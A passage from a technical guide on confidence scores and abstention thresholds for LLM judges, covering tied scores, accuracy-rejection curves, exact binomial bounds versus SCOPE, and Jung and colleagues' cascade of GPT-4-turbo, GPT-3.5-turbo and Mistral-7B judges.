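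| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 95 | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| 80 | 30 | 21 | 9 |

The developer wants at most 5% errors among the accepted verdicts. A threshold of 98 gives her no errors but only 10% coverage. Lowering it to 95 adds all sixty verdicts of the middle group, and 6 of the 70 accepted verdicts are then wrong, or 8.6%. She could meet her target by accepting ten of the sixty at random, but the selection would be arbitrary and coverage would still be only 20%.

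Qwen3-32B's scores on SST-2 caused the same difficulty. One threshold excluded 23.6% of the labels and left an accuracy of 97.9%. The next stricter one excluded 39.7% and left 98.7%. A developer who needed 98% would have had to exclude another 16% of the labels to make up the missing tenth of a point. The threshold after that would also have excluded the large block of labels scored 95, bringing the total excluded to about nine-tenths.

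### How ties distort evaluations

Merdjanovska and colleagues measured how useful each confidence score is with an accuracy-rejection curve. The horizontal axis is the share of verdicts refused, starting with the least confident, and the vertical axis is the accuracy of the rest. Tian and colleagues used the same curve but plotted it against the share accepted. A larger area under the curve means a better score, and by convention accuracy is set to 1 when every verdict is refused.

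For the 100 verdicts above, the curve has only a few real points. Accuracy is 85% with nothing refused, 91.4% with 30% refused and 100% with 90% refused. The area depends on how one fills the gaps. Stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy at its last value until the next block is gone, which gives

$$0.3 \times 0.85 + 0.6 \times 0.914 + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.904.$$

Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines and gives 0.939. The extra 3.5 points come from thresholds that do not exist.

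The choice changed the ranking of the methods that Merdjanovska and colleagues compared. Their table for Qwen3-32B, averaged over the four tasks, includes two methods that sample four replies. One uses the share of replies that agree on the label, and the other averages the four stated confidences. "Two guesses" prompts the judge for its two most likely labels and a probability for each. Ranks are in brackets.

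| Score | Area, linear | Area, stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of four replies | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Stated confidence, two guesses | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

Agreement dropped from first to last because four replies can produce only a few shares, so many cases tie. Suppose all four replies agree in 80% of cases and are right in 75% of those. No threshold can split this group, but drawing a straight line from 75% up to the conventional 100% adds 0.8 × 0.125, or 10 points of area. Token probabilities have almost no ties, so their area was the same both ways.

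Merdjanovska and colleagues found linear interpolation in the public code of several earlier studies, where it inflates the results for stated confidence. Anyone comparing scores should use the stepwise area or, more simply, the coverage and error rate at thresholds they could actually set.

### Weighting the digits

When a model writes "95", it chooses each digit from a probability distribution, and the written number discards the rest of that distribution. Merdjanovska and colleagues recover it by averaging over all the digits that the model could have written. If $x_1$ is the tens digit and $x_2$ the units digit, the score is

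$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(x_1 = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(x_2 = d).$$

Suppose a judge writes "95" for two verdicts. For both, the units digit is 5 with probability 0.9 and 8 with probability 0.1, which contributes 5.3. In the first verdict, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.99 and 8 with probability 0.01, which contributes 89.9, so the score is 95.2. In the second, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so the tens digit contributes 88 and the score is 93.3, which breaks the tie.

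The formula is an approximation, because the API shows the units digit's probabilities only for the tens digit that the model wrote. It also works only if each digit is a separate token. If the vocabulary has single tokens for numbers such as "95", the developer can average over whole numbers instead.

With this change, Qwen3-32B's scores on SST-2 took 630 different values instead of eight. Reaching 98% accuracy now required refusing 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. Averaged over the four tasks, the stepwise area rose from 0.713 to 0.736. This gain is about the same as that from averaging four stated confidences, but takes a quarter of the compute.

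AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. Digit weighting mostly supplies the missing thresholds and does little for a judge that is confidently wrong. It also requires logprobs, so it can't help with models for which stated confidence is the only cheap option, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to which Merdjanovska and colleagues could not apply it.

A developer who has logprobs could use the label's own probability instead of asking for a number. Which is better may depend on whether the judge reasons first. When Merdjanovska and colleagues switched on Qwen3-32B's reasoning, the AUROC of the label's probability fell from 0.623 to 0.529, close to chance, while that of plain stated confidence stayed at 0.66. These results favour asking for the number when a judge reasons before its verdict, although the tasks involved sorting short texts rather than comparing long answers.

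## Setting the threshold, and how well the score must rank

A developer needs labelled examples to set a threshold, whichever of the two scores she uses. Reading the threshold straight off the scale, for example by accepting every verdict with a score of at least 0.90 to keep errors to 10%, is unreliable. Jung and colleagues tried this method with GPT-4-turbo as the judge, on 1,000 random splits of each of three datasets. The accepted verdicts met the target in 42% of runs on TL;DR, a summarization dataset, in 2.4% on Auto-J, a benchmark for judges, and in 0.1% on conversations from Chatbot Arena.

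### From labels to a threshold

The procedure has five steps:

1. Build the calibration set by drawing a random sample of the cases that the judge will face and having people label them. If several people label each case, use the majority label.
2. Run the judge on the sample and record each verdict, its score and whether it was right.
3. Fix $\alpha$, the highest accepted-set error that is tolerable.
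4. At each candidate threshold, count the accepted verdicts, $m$, and the errors among them, $k$.
5. Correct the observed error rate $k/m$ for the size of the sample, and choose the lowest threshold that still passes.

The fifth step is the hard one, because a threshold can meet the target on the calibration set by luck. In the earlier example, a judge gave 100 verdicts at three levels of stated confidence, 98, 95 and 80. Suppose these verdicts are the calibration set and $\alpha$ is 0.10. At a threshold of 95, six of the 70 accepted verdicts are wrong, an error rate of 8.6%, which is below $\alpha$. But if the true error rate at that threshold were 12%, a sample of 70 would still contain six or fewer errors a quarter of the time. Searching through many thresholds for one that meets the target makes such luck more likely.

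Jung and colleagues also tested this uncorrected method, choosing the lowest threshold whose observed error was below the target. Because the method leaves no margin for error, it met the target in only about half of runs with GPT-4-turbo: 47.5% on TL;DR, 54.4% on Chatbot Arena and 56.5% on Auto-J.

### An exact bound on the error

Jung and colleagues' correction replaces the observed error rate with an upper bound. At a fixed threshold, every accepted verdict has the same unknown probability $R$ of being wrong, so the number of errors among $m$ accepted verdicts follows a binomial distribution. The bound is the largest $R$ that would still produce $k$ or fewer errors with probability at least $\delta$:

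$$R^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(m, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $\delta$ is the tolerated chance that the bound is too low; Jung and colleagues use 0.10. The threshold passes if $R^{+} \le \alpha$.

With no errors, the probability in the formula is $(1-R)^m$. For $\alpha = \delta = 0.10$, the developer therefore needs $0.9^m \le 0.1$. Since $0.9^{21}$ is 0.109 and $0.9^{22}$ is 0.098, she needs 22 accepted verdicts. With one error, the condition becomes

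$$0.9^m + m \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{m-1} \le 0.1,$$

and she needs 38.

Statisticians call this the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* gives it as the $1-\delta$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $m-k$. For two errors among 40 accepted verdicts, the spreadsheet formula `BETA.INV(0.9, 3, 38)` returns about 12.8%, compared with an observed error rate of 5%.

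The bound holds for one threshold fixed in advance. Someone who computes it at fifty thresholds and keeps the best result is more likely to pick one that looks good only by chance. Jung and colleagues avoid this with fixed-sequence testing. They order the thresholds in advance from strict to lenient, starting for example at 0.999, and test them one by one. They stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If the first threshold fails, the judge abstains on everything.

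This needs no further correction, however many thresholds are on the list. The search can end on a threshold whose true error rate is above $\alpha$ only if it accepts the first such threshold in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$.

With fixed-sequence testing, one unlucky failure near the top ends the search, even if more lenient thresholds would pass. The Bonferroni correction avoids this by dividing $\delta$ among all the thresholds, so the developer can choose any that passes. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* uses it as a conservative option when searching over pairs of thresholds. This makes each test stricter. With 20 thresholds, each gets a $\delta$ of 0.005, and a threshold with no errors among its accepted verdicts needs 51 of them to pass instead of 22. Jung and colleagues preferred fixed-sequence testing because they thought Bonferroni could be too conservative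 for a long list.

### A budget for errors

SCOPE, the method of Badshah and colleagues, uses a simpler condition. Let $e_i$ be 1 if verdict $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. A threshold passes if

$$\sum_{i\ \text{accepted}} (e_i - \alpha) \le -1.$$

Each right verdict lowers the sum by $\alpha$ and each wrong one raises it by $1-\alpha$. The −1 is meant to leave room for one future verdict, which can add at most $1-\alpha$. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025) developed this condition for question answering in *LEC* because they considered upper bounds like those of Jung and colleagues too conservative.

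The condition is the same as $k + 1 \le \alpha m$. At $\alpha = 0.10$, 10 accepted verdicts are enough if none is wrong, and 20 if one is. The second form is safer in code, because adding −0.1 ten times in floating point can give a result slightly above −1. The table compares the two rules at $\alpha = 0.10$, with $\delta = 0.10$ for the exact bound.

| Errors among accepted verdicts | Accepted verdicts needed, exact bound | Accepted verdicts needed, SCOPE |
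|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 10 |
| 1 | 38 | 20 |
| 2 | 52 | 30 |
| 5 | 91 | 60 |
| 10 | 152 | 110 |

SCOPE also searches differently. It takes the most lenient threshold that meets the condition, even if stricter ones fail.

The two rules disagree about the judge with 100 verdicts. At a threshold of 95, six of the 70 accepted verdicts are wrong, which just meets SCOPE's condition, so coverage is 70%. Under the exact bound, the search stops at 98, where only ten verdicts are accepted and the bound is 20.6% even though none are wrong, so the judge abstains on everything. The search never reaches 95, where the bound of 14.6% would also fail. With 1,000 labels in the same proportions, 98 would pass easily, but 95 would still narrowly fail, with a bound of 10.1%.

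### What each guarantee promises

The exact bound's guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$ over calibration sets. With $\delta = 0.1$, if many developers each labelled their own random sample, at least 90% of them would have a true accepted-set error of at most $\alpha$, counting those whose judge abstains on everything as successes.

SCOPE's guarantee covers the average error rate over calibration sets and future verdicts. An average of 10% could mean 7% for half of the developers and 13% for the other half. A developer who labels one calibration set and relies on it for a year gets only one of these rates, so the first guarantee suits her better. SCOPE's may be enough for someone who sets many thresholds and cares about their overall error rate. Both guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones.

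Both methods worked as intended in their own experiments. Jung and colleagues' full method, which applies the exact bound to a chain of judges, met its targets in 90.2% to 91.0% of runs on the three datasets. In SCOPE's main tests at $\alpha = 0.10$, the error rate among accepted judgments averaged between 0.097 and 0.099.

However, SCOPE's proof has a gap. The rule picks a threshold because few of the calibration verdicts above it are wrong, but the proof assumes that a future verdict is still interchangeable with those verdicts after that choice. The proof in *LEC* makes the same assumption.

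Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time and its scores are random numbers. The ten calibration verdicts with the highest scores will all be right with probability $0.75^{10}$, or 5.6%, and SCOPE then sets a threshold. It can also set one further down the ranking, which raises the share of calibration sets that produce a threshold to about 7%. The verdicts accepted under it are wrong 25% of the time, because a random score cannot filter out errors. The other 93% of calibration sets lead to no accepted verdicts, so the overall error rate among accepted verdicts is 25%, above the theorem's limit of 10%.

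The exact bound passes this test. If the first threshold accepts 22 calibration verdicts, all 22 are correct in only 0.2% of calibration sets, well below the 10% that $\delta$ allows.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) showed that average guarantees of this type can fail by any amount if a stricter threshold can increase the loss. A stricter threshold can increase accepted-set error, as the table of ten verdicts showed. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), Angelopoulos proves a weaker guarantee for nearly the same rule, with 0 in place of −1. This guarantee allows for extra error, depending on how far the threshold moves through the ranking when one case is removed from the data. The threshold hardly moves if the score ranks well, because the error rate then crosses $\alpha$ cleanly, but removing one case can move it a long way if the error rate hovers around $\alpha$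 over a long stretch of the ranking.

Angelopoulos tested the rule on an image classifier with 1,000 labelled images and a target accuracy of 90%. The estimated allowance was 0.006, and without it accuracy was just below 90%. With 1,000 labels, this allowance means requiring a sum of −6 instead of −1. A developer can estimate the allowance from her own labels by resampling the calibration set with replacement, removing each case in turn, recomputing the threshold and averaging the change in the loss.

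Choosing the threshold from a short list of candidates also helps. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that for a finite list, the excess risk grows only with the logarithm of the list's length and shrinks as the calibration set grows.

The exact bound is the better default because its guarantee does not depend on the quality of the score. SCOPE's rule usually accepts more verdicts than the exact bound, and it is reasonable when there are many labels and the score is known to rank well.

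Some papers control a different quantity under a similar name. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) limits wrong accepted verdicts as a share of all cases, counting abstentions as no error. This loss cannot increase as the threshold rises, so the standard average guarantee applies. But the error rate among accepted verdicts can be much higher. In the table of ten verdicts, one of the four above a threshold of 0.90 is wrong, which is 10% of all cases but 25% of the accepted ones. Before choosing $\alpha$, a developer should check whether her method measures errors as a share of all cases or only of accepted ones.

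### What rescaling can and cannot change

The exact bound uses only the counts of accepted verdicts and errors, so it holds even if the confidence score is uncalibrated or poor. The guarantee would still hold if the score were the length of the question, though the judge would probably abstain on nearly everything.

Jung and colleagues say their guarantee holds for any "near-monotonic" score, one whose error rate tends to rise as the threshold falls. Fixed-sequence testing is valid without this property, but the property affects coverage, because the search reaches lower thresholds when errors are concentrated among the lowest scores.

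Like temperature scaling with two labels, any strictly increasing rescaling leaves the order of the verdicts unchanged. One example is Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve

$$s' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

to labelled examples. If $a$ is positive, the developer only has to translate the threshold. If $a$ is negative, the order reverses, and an AUROC of 0.4 becomes 0.6. Badshah and colleagues use such a translation themselves. They calibrate on the entropy of the judge's preference but report AUROC on the larger of the two probabilities. With two labels, accepting an entropy of at most 0.20 is the same as accepting a probability of at least 0.95.

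Two variants can change the ranking. Isotonic regression may map different scores to the same value, which creates ties and removes the thresholds that would have separated them. Platt scaling can reorder verdicts if the developer applies it to the probability of label A instead of the confidence score. Suppose one verdict is A with a logit gap of 2 and another is B with a gap of 2.5. A shift of 1 towards A changes the gaps to 3 and 1.5, so the first verdict becomes the more confident one. If the judge was biased towards B, the new ranking may well be better.

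### From AUROC to coverage

Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time and the developer wants at most 10% errors. Let $G$ be the share of right verdicts that pass the threshold and $W$ the share of wrong ones. Her condition is

$$\frac{0.25\,W}{0.25\,W + 0.75\,G} \le 0.10,$$

which simplifies to $G \ge 3W$. Right verdicts must be at least three times as likely to pass as wrong ones.

The coverage this leaves depends on how the scores are distributed. A simple assumption is that right and wrong verdicts both have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean for right verdicts is higher by $d$. Then the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. An AUROC of 0.8 corresponds to a $d$ of 1.19. At a threshold 0.77 above the mean for wrong verdicts, 66% of the right verdicts and 22% of the wrong ones pass. If 75% of all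 verdicts are right, coverage is 0.75 × 0.66 + 0.25 × 0.22, or about 55%.

The table repeats this calculation for other values of AUROC and for a judge that is right 85% of the time. These figures are calculated from the assumed distributions, not measured in an experiment. They also leave out the corrections for sample size, which reduce coverage further.

| AUROC | Coverage at 75% accuracy | Coverage at 85% accuracy |
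|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.4% | 28% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 93% |
| 1.0 | 83% | 94% |

For the weaker judge, a score with an AUROC of 0.6 has almost no practical use, although it is clearly better than chance. Scores become usable at an AUROC of about 0.7. The stronger judge gets more coverage at 0.7 than the weaker one does at 0.8, so improving the judge can help more than improving the score.

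A judge that already meets the target on all its verdicts needs no threshold. GPT-6 Astra, which is 92.5% accurate on RewardBench, meets the target at $\alpha = 0.10$. It would need to abstain on this benchmark only under a stricter target, and stricter targets require more labels. At $\alpha = 0.03$, the exact bound requires 76 accepted verdicts without an error.

AUROC alone does not determine coverage, because it counts every part of the ranking equally, while a strict threshold uses only the top. Suppose a judge gives 75 right and 25 wrong verdicts. One score puts 30 of the right verdicts at the top and gives all the others the same lower value. Its AUROC is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7, and the developer can accept the top 30 with no errors. A second score puts ten of the wrong verdicts at the bottom and gives all the others the same higher value. Its AUROC is also 0.7, but the 90 verdicts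 above the bottom group include 15 errors, or 16.7%. No threshold can separate those errors from the right verdicts, so coverage at the 10% target is zero.

AUROC is therefore useful for ruling out unusable scores. To choose between two plausible ones, the developer should compare their coverage at her own $\alpha$.

### When the search starts in the wrong place

A search that starts at 0.999 can fail even with a good score. Suppose 475 of 500 calibration verdicts score above 0.999, much like the pattern Qi and colleagues reported for GPT-4.1-mini. If the judge is right 75% of the time, the first test covers almost the whole calibration set, with an error rate of around 25%. The test fails and the judge abstains on everything, although a higher threshold that the search never tried, such as 0.99999, might have worked very well.

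The search can also end at the first step because too few verdicts reach the threshold. If only five of the 500 verdicts reach 0.999, the bound is 37% even when all five are right.

The developer can fix this by setting the thresholds by rank. She runs the judge on a few hundred separate, unlabelled cases, finds the score cutoffs for accepting the top 10%, 15%, 20% and so on, and uses them as the thresholds, in that order. With 500 calibration labels, the first threshold accepts about 50 verdicts, enough to pass even if one is wrong. The guarantee still holds because she fixed the list without looking at the calibration labels.

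She also has to store the scores precisely enough to tell them apart. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, rounds every probability above about 0.998 to exactly 1, so 0.999, 0.9999 and 0.99999 become tied. Logprobs or logit gaps at higher precision avoid these ties. The logit gaps for those three probabilities, for example, are 6.9, 9.2 and 11.5.

SCOPE's rule has no starting point to get wrong, since it can consider every score in the calibration set.

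### How many cases to label

The minimum of 22 accepted verdicts applies only if all of them are right, which is unlikely even at a good threshold. Suppose the true accepted-set error at some threshold is 5%, half the target. The exact bound then passes with these probabilities, at $\alpha = \delta = 0.10$:

| Accepted verdicts | Errors allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 32% |
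| 52 | 2 | 51% |
| 91 | 5 | 70% |
| 152 | 10 | 86% |

A developer who wants a good chance of passing therefore needs about 150 accepted verdicts. If she expects to accept 30% of cases, she has to label about 500. The real chance of passing is somewhat lower with fixed-sequence testing, because the stricter thresholds have to pass too. Jung and colleagues used calibration sets of 500 and 392 cases, and Badshah and colleagues used 1,000. About 500 labelled cases seems a sensible starting point for a 10% target. A 5% target takes roughly twice as many, because the exact bound then requires 45 accepted verdicts with no errors, or 77 with one.

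Estimates of AUROC are also less precise than they look. The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation, gives these 95% intervals for a measured AUROC of 0.70 when the judge is right 75% of the time:

| Labelled cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 to 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| 500 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

Even the interval for 500 cases allows a wide range of coverage. Under the normal model, coverage at the 10% target is 8% if the AUROC is 0.65 and 41% if it is 0.75.

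The precision of the AUROC estimate depends mostly on the number of wrong verdicts. If the judge is right 93% of the time, 200 labelled cases contain only about 14 errors, and the interval around an AUROC of 0.70 runs from 0.58 to 0.82. Strong judges therefore need a larger sample, or a separate sample with added hard cases that is used only to measure AUROC. Setting the threshold still requires a random sample.

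To compare two scores, the developer should measure both on the same cases and compute an interval for the difference in AUROC, because the scores' separate intervals can overlap even when one score is reliably better. A simple method is to resample the cases with replacement 1,000 times, recompute both AUROCs each time, and take the middle 95% of the differences.

She should not use the calibration set for this comparison. If she tries five prompts on the same labels and keeps the one with the most coverage, that prompt may again have won by luck, and neither guarantee accounts for the selection. It is safer to split the labels, choose the prompt and the score on one part, and set the threshold on the other.

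## Preference judging with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral-7B

Tian and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues tested confidence scores on questions that the model answered itself. *Trust or Escalate*, which Jung and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, compared the scores on three judges: OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, and Mistral-7B, a small open model. All three are now several generations old, and with a plain prompt they agreed with the human majority in only 62% to 76% of cases. A current judge should therefore make fewer errors, and its scores may rank them differently. The results below are the same in the preprint and in the version sent to the conference's reviewers.

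The comparison used AlpacaEval, which has two chatbot answers for each instruction, and TL;DR, which has two summaries of each forum post. The researchers left out ties and counted a verdict as right if it matched the choice of most human annotators. For predictive probability, they took the probability of the judge's preferred label, with no reasoning before it. For verbalized confidence, they asked the judge to state its confidence as a number, as Tian and colleagues had done.

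### The two cheap scores

The table gives the AUROC of both scores and of simulated annotators, the costlier method that Jung and colleagues proposed.

| Judge | Dataset | Predictive probability | Verbalized confidence | Simulated annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | AlpacaEval | 0.642 | 0.550 | 0.723 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | AlpacaEval | 0.581 | 0.505 | 0.632 |
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval | 0.457 | 0.490 | 0.632 |
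| GPT-4-turbo | TL;DR | 0.731 | 0.548 | 0.755 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | TL;DR | 0.653 | 0.607 | 0.704 |
| Mistral-7B | TL;DR | 0.613 | 0.578 | 0.654 |

Predictive probability ranked verdicts better than verbalized confidence in five of the six rows. The exception is Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval, where neither score beat chance. Verbalized confidence was weak even for the strongest judge, at about 0.55 on both datasets.

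ECE does not reflect this difference. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, it was 0.217 for predictive probability and 0.215 for verbalized confidence. On TL;DR, the values were 0.196 and 0.194. For the two weaker judges, the two methods' ECEs differed by at most 0.04.

Both scores were far too high. On AlpacaEval, people agreed with only 76% of GPT-4-turbo's verdicts in the top confidence bin, with either score. Jung and colleagues point out that a judge can be as accurate as a typical human annotator and still overestimate how often the majority of annotators will agree with it.

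The normal model from the discussion of thresholds gives a rough idea of what these AUROCs mean for abstention. The next table applies it to GPT-4-turbo, using the judge's accuracy with each method and a 10% error limit. As before, these are calculated values without the correction for sample size.

| Dataset | Predictive probability | Verbalized confidence | Simulated annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
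| AlpacaEval | 3% | about 0% | 27% |
| TL;DR | 38% | about 0% | 55% |

Predictive probability would have been a usable score on TL;DR, but with the same judge and the same method of reading the score, it would have left almost every case undecided on AlpacaEval.

### Simulated annotators

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, and a single pass through a model may not reflect that. Simulated annotators try to reproduce the disagreement:

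1. Collect a few example comparisons, $K$, from each of $N$ human annotators, along with the choices they made.
2. Write $N$ prompts for the new case. Each contains one annotator's examples and asks the judge to predict that annotator's verdict.
3. Read the probability of each label from each prompt and average over the prompts.

The label with the highest average is the verdict, and that average is the confidence score:

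$$c(x) = \max_{y} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} p\bigl(y \mid x;\, (x_{1,j}, y_{1,j}), \dots, (x_{K,j}, y_{K,j})\bigr)$$

Here $x_{i,j}$ is the $i$-th example comparison from annotator $j$, and $y_{i,j}$ is that annotator's choice. Suppose five prompts give answer A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.97, 0.30 and 0.88. The verdict is A with a score of 0.80. With only the first prompt, the score would have been 0.95.

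In the AUROC comparison, Jung and colleagues simulated five annotators with five examples each, so every verdict took five calls with long prompts. The method reduced GPT-4-turbo's ECE to 0.095 on AlpacaEval and 0.039 on TL;DR. On AlpacaEval, people agreed with 89% of the verdicts in its top confidence bin, compared with 76% for the cheap confidence scores.

It also changed some of the verdicts. Mistral-7B's accuracy on AlpacaEval rose from 61.8% to 68.4%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 64.4% to 69.4%. The AUROC figures for these weaker judges therefore compare scores on partly different sets of right and wrong verdicts. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy rose by only 1 point on AlpacaEval and 3 points on TL;DR.

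More computation did not by itself improve the confidence scores. With Mistral-7B, the researchers also tried four scores that required 20 written chains of reasoning per case. The best was semantic entropy, which groups the chains by meaning and measures how widely probability is spread across the groups. Its AUROC was 0.572 on AlpacaEval and 0.650 on TL;DR, against 0.632 and 0.654 for simulated annotators, which used a quarter as many calls.

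### Random labels

Jung and colleagues tested whether the method works because it simulates people. They kept the example comparisons but replaced the annotators' choices with coin flips. In another variant, they used the majority's choice for every example, so the prompts differed only in which comparisons they contained. The table shows the results for GPT-4-turbo.

| Method | AUROC, AlpacaEval | ECE, AlpacaEval | AUROC, TL;DR | ECE, TL;DR |
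|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no examples | 0.642 | 0.217 | 0.731 | 0.196 |
| Five prompts, random labels | 0.705 | 0.113 | 0.734 | 0.079 |
| Five prompts, majority labels | 0.718 | 0.106 | 0.755 | 0.062 |
| Five prompts, individual labels | 0.723 | 0.095 | 0.755 | 0.039 |

On AlpacaEval, random labels produced 0.063 of the total AUROC gain of 0.081, so most of the improvement there cannot come from learning what annotators prefer. On TL;DR, nearly all of the gain depended on real labels, but the gain was only 0.024.

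Random labels also produced most of the fall in ECE on both datasets. This may be because contradictory examples make the model less confident in all its judgments, which brings its overconfident scores closer to its accuracy.

Jung and colleagues conclude that simulating diverse preferences helps, and their figures show a small effect. Individual labels beat majority labels by 0.005 on AlpacaEval and did not beat them on TL;DR, so a developer with only one label per example loses little. All three variants put examples in the prompt and averaged five prompts, so the experiment does not show how much each contributes to the remaining gain.

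### Three judges in a row

Jung and colleagues then used the scores in a cascade, which tries cheaper judges first. Mistral-7B judges each case, and the cascade accepts the verdict if the score reaches that model's threshold. Otherwise the case goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and, if that model's score is also below its threshold, to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo's score is too low as well, the cascade abstains.

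Each judge has its own threshold, chosen with the exact bound and fixed-sequence testing. The researchers calibrate the second judge only on the labelled cases that the first left undecided, and the third only on those that both left undecided. To keep the chance of any threshold being too lenient at 10%, they allow each judge a third of that chance, about 3.3%. At a 10% error target, a threshold with no errors then needs 33 accepted verdicts to pass, instead of 22 for a single judge.

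They tested the cascade on TL;DR, on ChatArena (a sample of about 5,200 Chatbot Arena conversations) and on Auto-J, which also allows ties. The targets for agreement with people were 90%, 85% and 80% respectively. The table compares the cascade with the two simpler rules from the discussion of thresholds, one of which treats the raw confidence as accurate, while the other omits the correction for sample size. Each cell gives coverage, followed by the share of 1,000 random splits in which the accepted verdicts met the target.

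| Rule | TL;DR | ChatArena | Auto-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence, GPT-4-turbo only | 89.6%, 42.0% | 95.2%, 0.1% | 72.0%, 2.4% |
| Raw confidence, cascade | 64.6%, 0.0% | 79.7%, 0.3% | 84.4%, 0.8% |
| No correction, GPT-4-turbo only | 57.7%, 47.5% | 60.9%, 54.4% | 42.9%, 56.5% |
| Exact bound, cascade | 55.7%, 90.8% | 63.2%, 91.0% | 42.6%, 90.2% |

Trusting raw confidence gives high coverage because the scores are inflated. Its 42.0% success rate on TL;DR looks like an error, because GPT-4-turbo was right in at most 79% of the TL;DR cases in the AUROC comparison. Trusting raw confidence accepted 89.6% of the verdicts. Even if every rejected verdict had been wrong, at most 88% of the accepted ones could have been right, which is below the target.

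The sample-size correction seems to reduce coverage only slightly, if at all. Compared with the uncorrected rule, the cascade's coverage was 2 points lower on TL;DR, about the same on Auto-J and 2.3 points higher on ChatArena. The comparison is not exact, because the uncorrected rule used one judge and the cascade used three.

The cascade missed its target agreement by at most 1.4 percentage points. The lowest agreement in any of the 1,000 splits was 84.3% on ChatArena, against a target of 85%, and 88.6% on TL;DR, against a target of 90%.

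### One annotator or five

The cost results are the most useful part of the study for someone choosing a cheap score. Jung and colleagues ran the ChatArena cascade with one, two, three and five simulated annotators, again with an 85% target. A cost of 1 means one GPT-4-turbo call for every case, with the same kind of prompt. The costs include only calls to OpenAI's models, so Mistral-7B counts as free.

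| Simulated annotators | Coverage | Runs that met the target | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.9% | 90.3% | 0.655 |
| 2 | 61.5% | 90.8% | 1.288 |
| 3 | 62.1% | 90.3% | 1.920 |
| 5 | 63.2% | 91.0% | 2.849 |

Using five annotators instead of one raised coverage by 2.3 points and more than quadrupled the cost. For 1,000 cases, the 23 extra accepted verdicts cost as much as about 2,200 GPT-4-turbo calls, or roughly 95 calls each.

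With one simulated annotator, there is nothing to average, so the score is a predictive probability from a single pass. A score that needs only one pass therefore lost very little in this test. However, it differs from the predictive probability in the AUROC table because its prompt contains five worked examples and has the model predict an annotator's choice. Jung and colleagues did not run the cascade with the plain prompt, so their results do not show how much coverage that prompt would have lost.

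The examples also make each call more expensive. If each one is about as long as the case, they make the prompt roughly six times as long. But the examples come first and are the same for every case, so a provider that discounts repeated prompt beginnings would charge less for them.

Most of the money goes on cases that the cheap judges cannot settle. With five annotators, 48% of all cases reached GPT-4-turbo. It decided 11% of all cases, which made up only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts, and the cascade abstained on the other 37%. At five calls each, the cases that reached GPT-4-turbo account for about 2.4 of the total cost of 2.849.

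Lowering the agreement target reduces cost more than improving the confidence score does. With one annotator and a target of 80%, the cascade covered 77.6% of cases at a cost of 0.215, about a third of the cost at 85%. The researchers also tested a cascade without GPT-4-turbo, using Mistral-7B, the larger open model Mixtral-8×7B and GPT-3.5-turbo. At the 80% target, it covered 68.3% of cases at a cost of 0.126 and met the target in 90.8% of runs. GPT-4-turbo without abstention agreed with people 77.8% of the time and met the target in 13.9% of runs.

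### Cases on which people disagree

The cascade tended to abstain on cases where people also agreed less. Jung and colleagues tested it at a target of 90% on 600 ChatArena cases, each with new labels from three to five people. On average, 90.2% of annotators chose the majority's answer on the cases that the cascade decided, compared with 81.5% on the cases where it abstained. They also checked whether it was simply abstaining on pairs of answers that looked alike, and found no significant difference between the two groups in how much the answers overlapped in wording or in the ratio of their lengths.

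The gap is larger than it may seem because agreement cannot fall below 67%. When three people choose between two answers, at least two must agree. The score therefore partly reflects how contested a case is. Sending a contested case to one person may not settle it, because another person might well choose the other answer.

### A repeat with other open models

In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) make the missing comparison between a plain prompt, one simulated annotator and five simulated annotators. They used Mistral-7B, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B as judges on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena, TL;DR and HH-RLHF, a dataset of answers that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. These models are also much less capable than current ones. The table gives the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-72B.

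| Dataset | No examples | One annotator | Five annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.599 | 0.608 | 0.610 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.754 | 0.752 | 0.751 |
| TL;DR | 0.627 | 0.636 | 0.631 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.554 | 0.637 | 0.647 |

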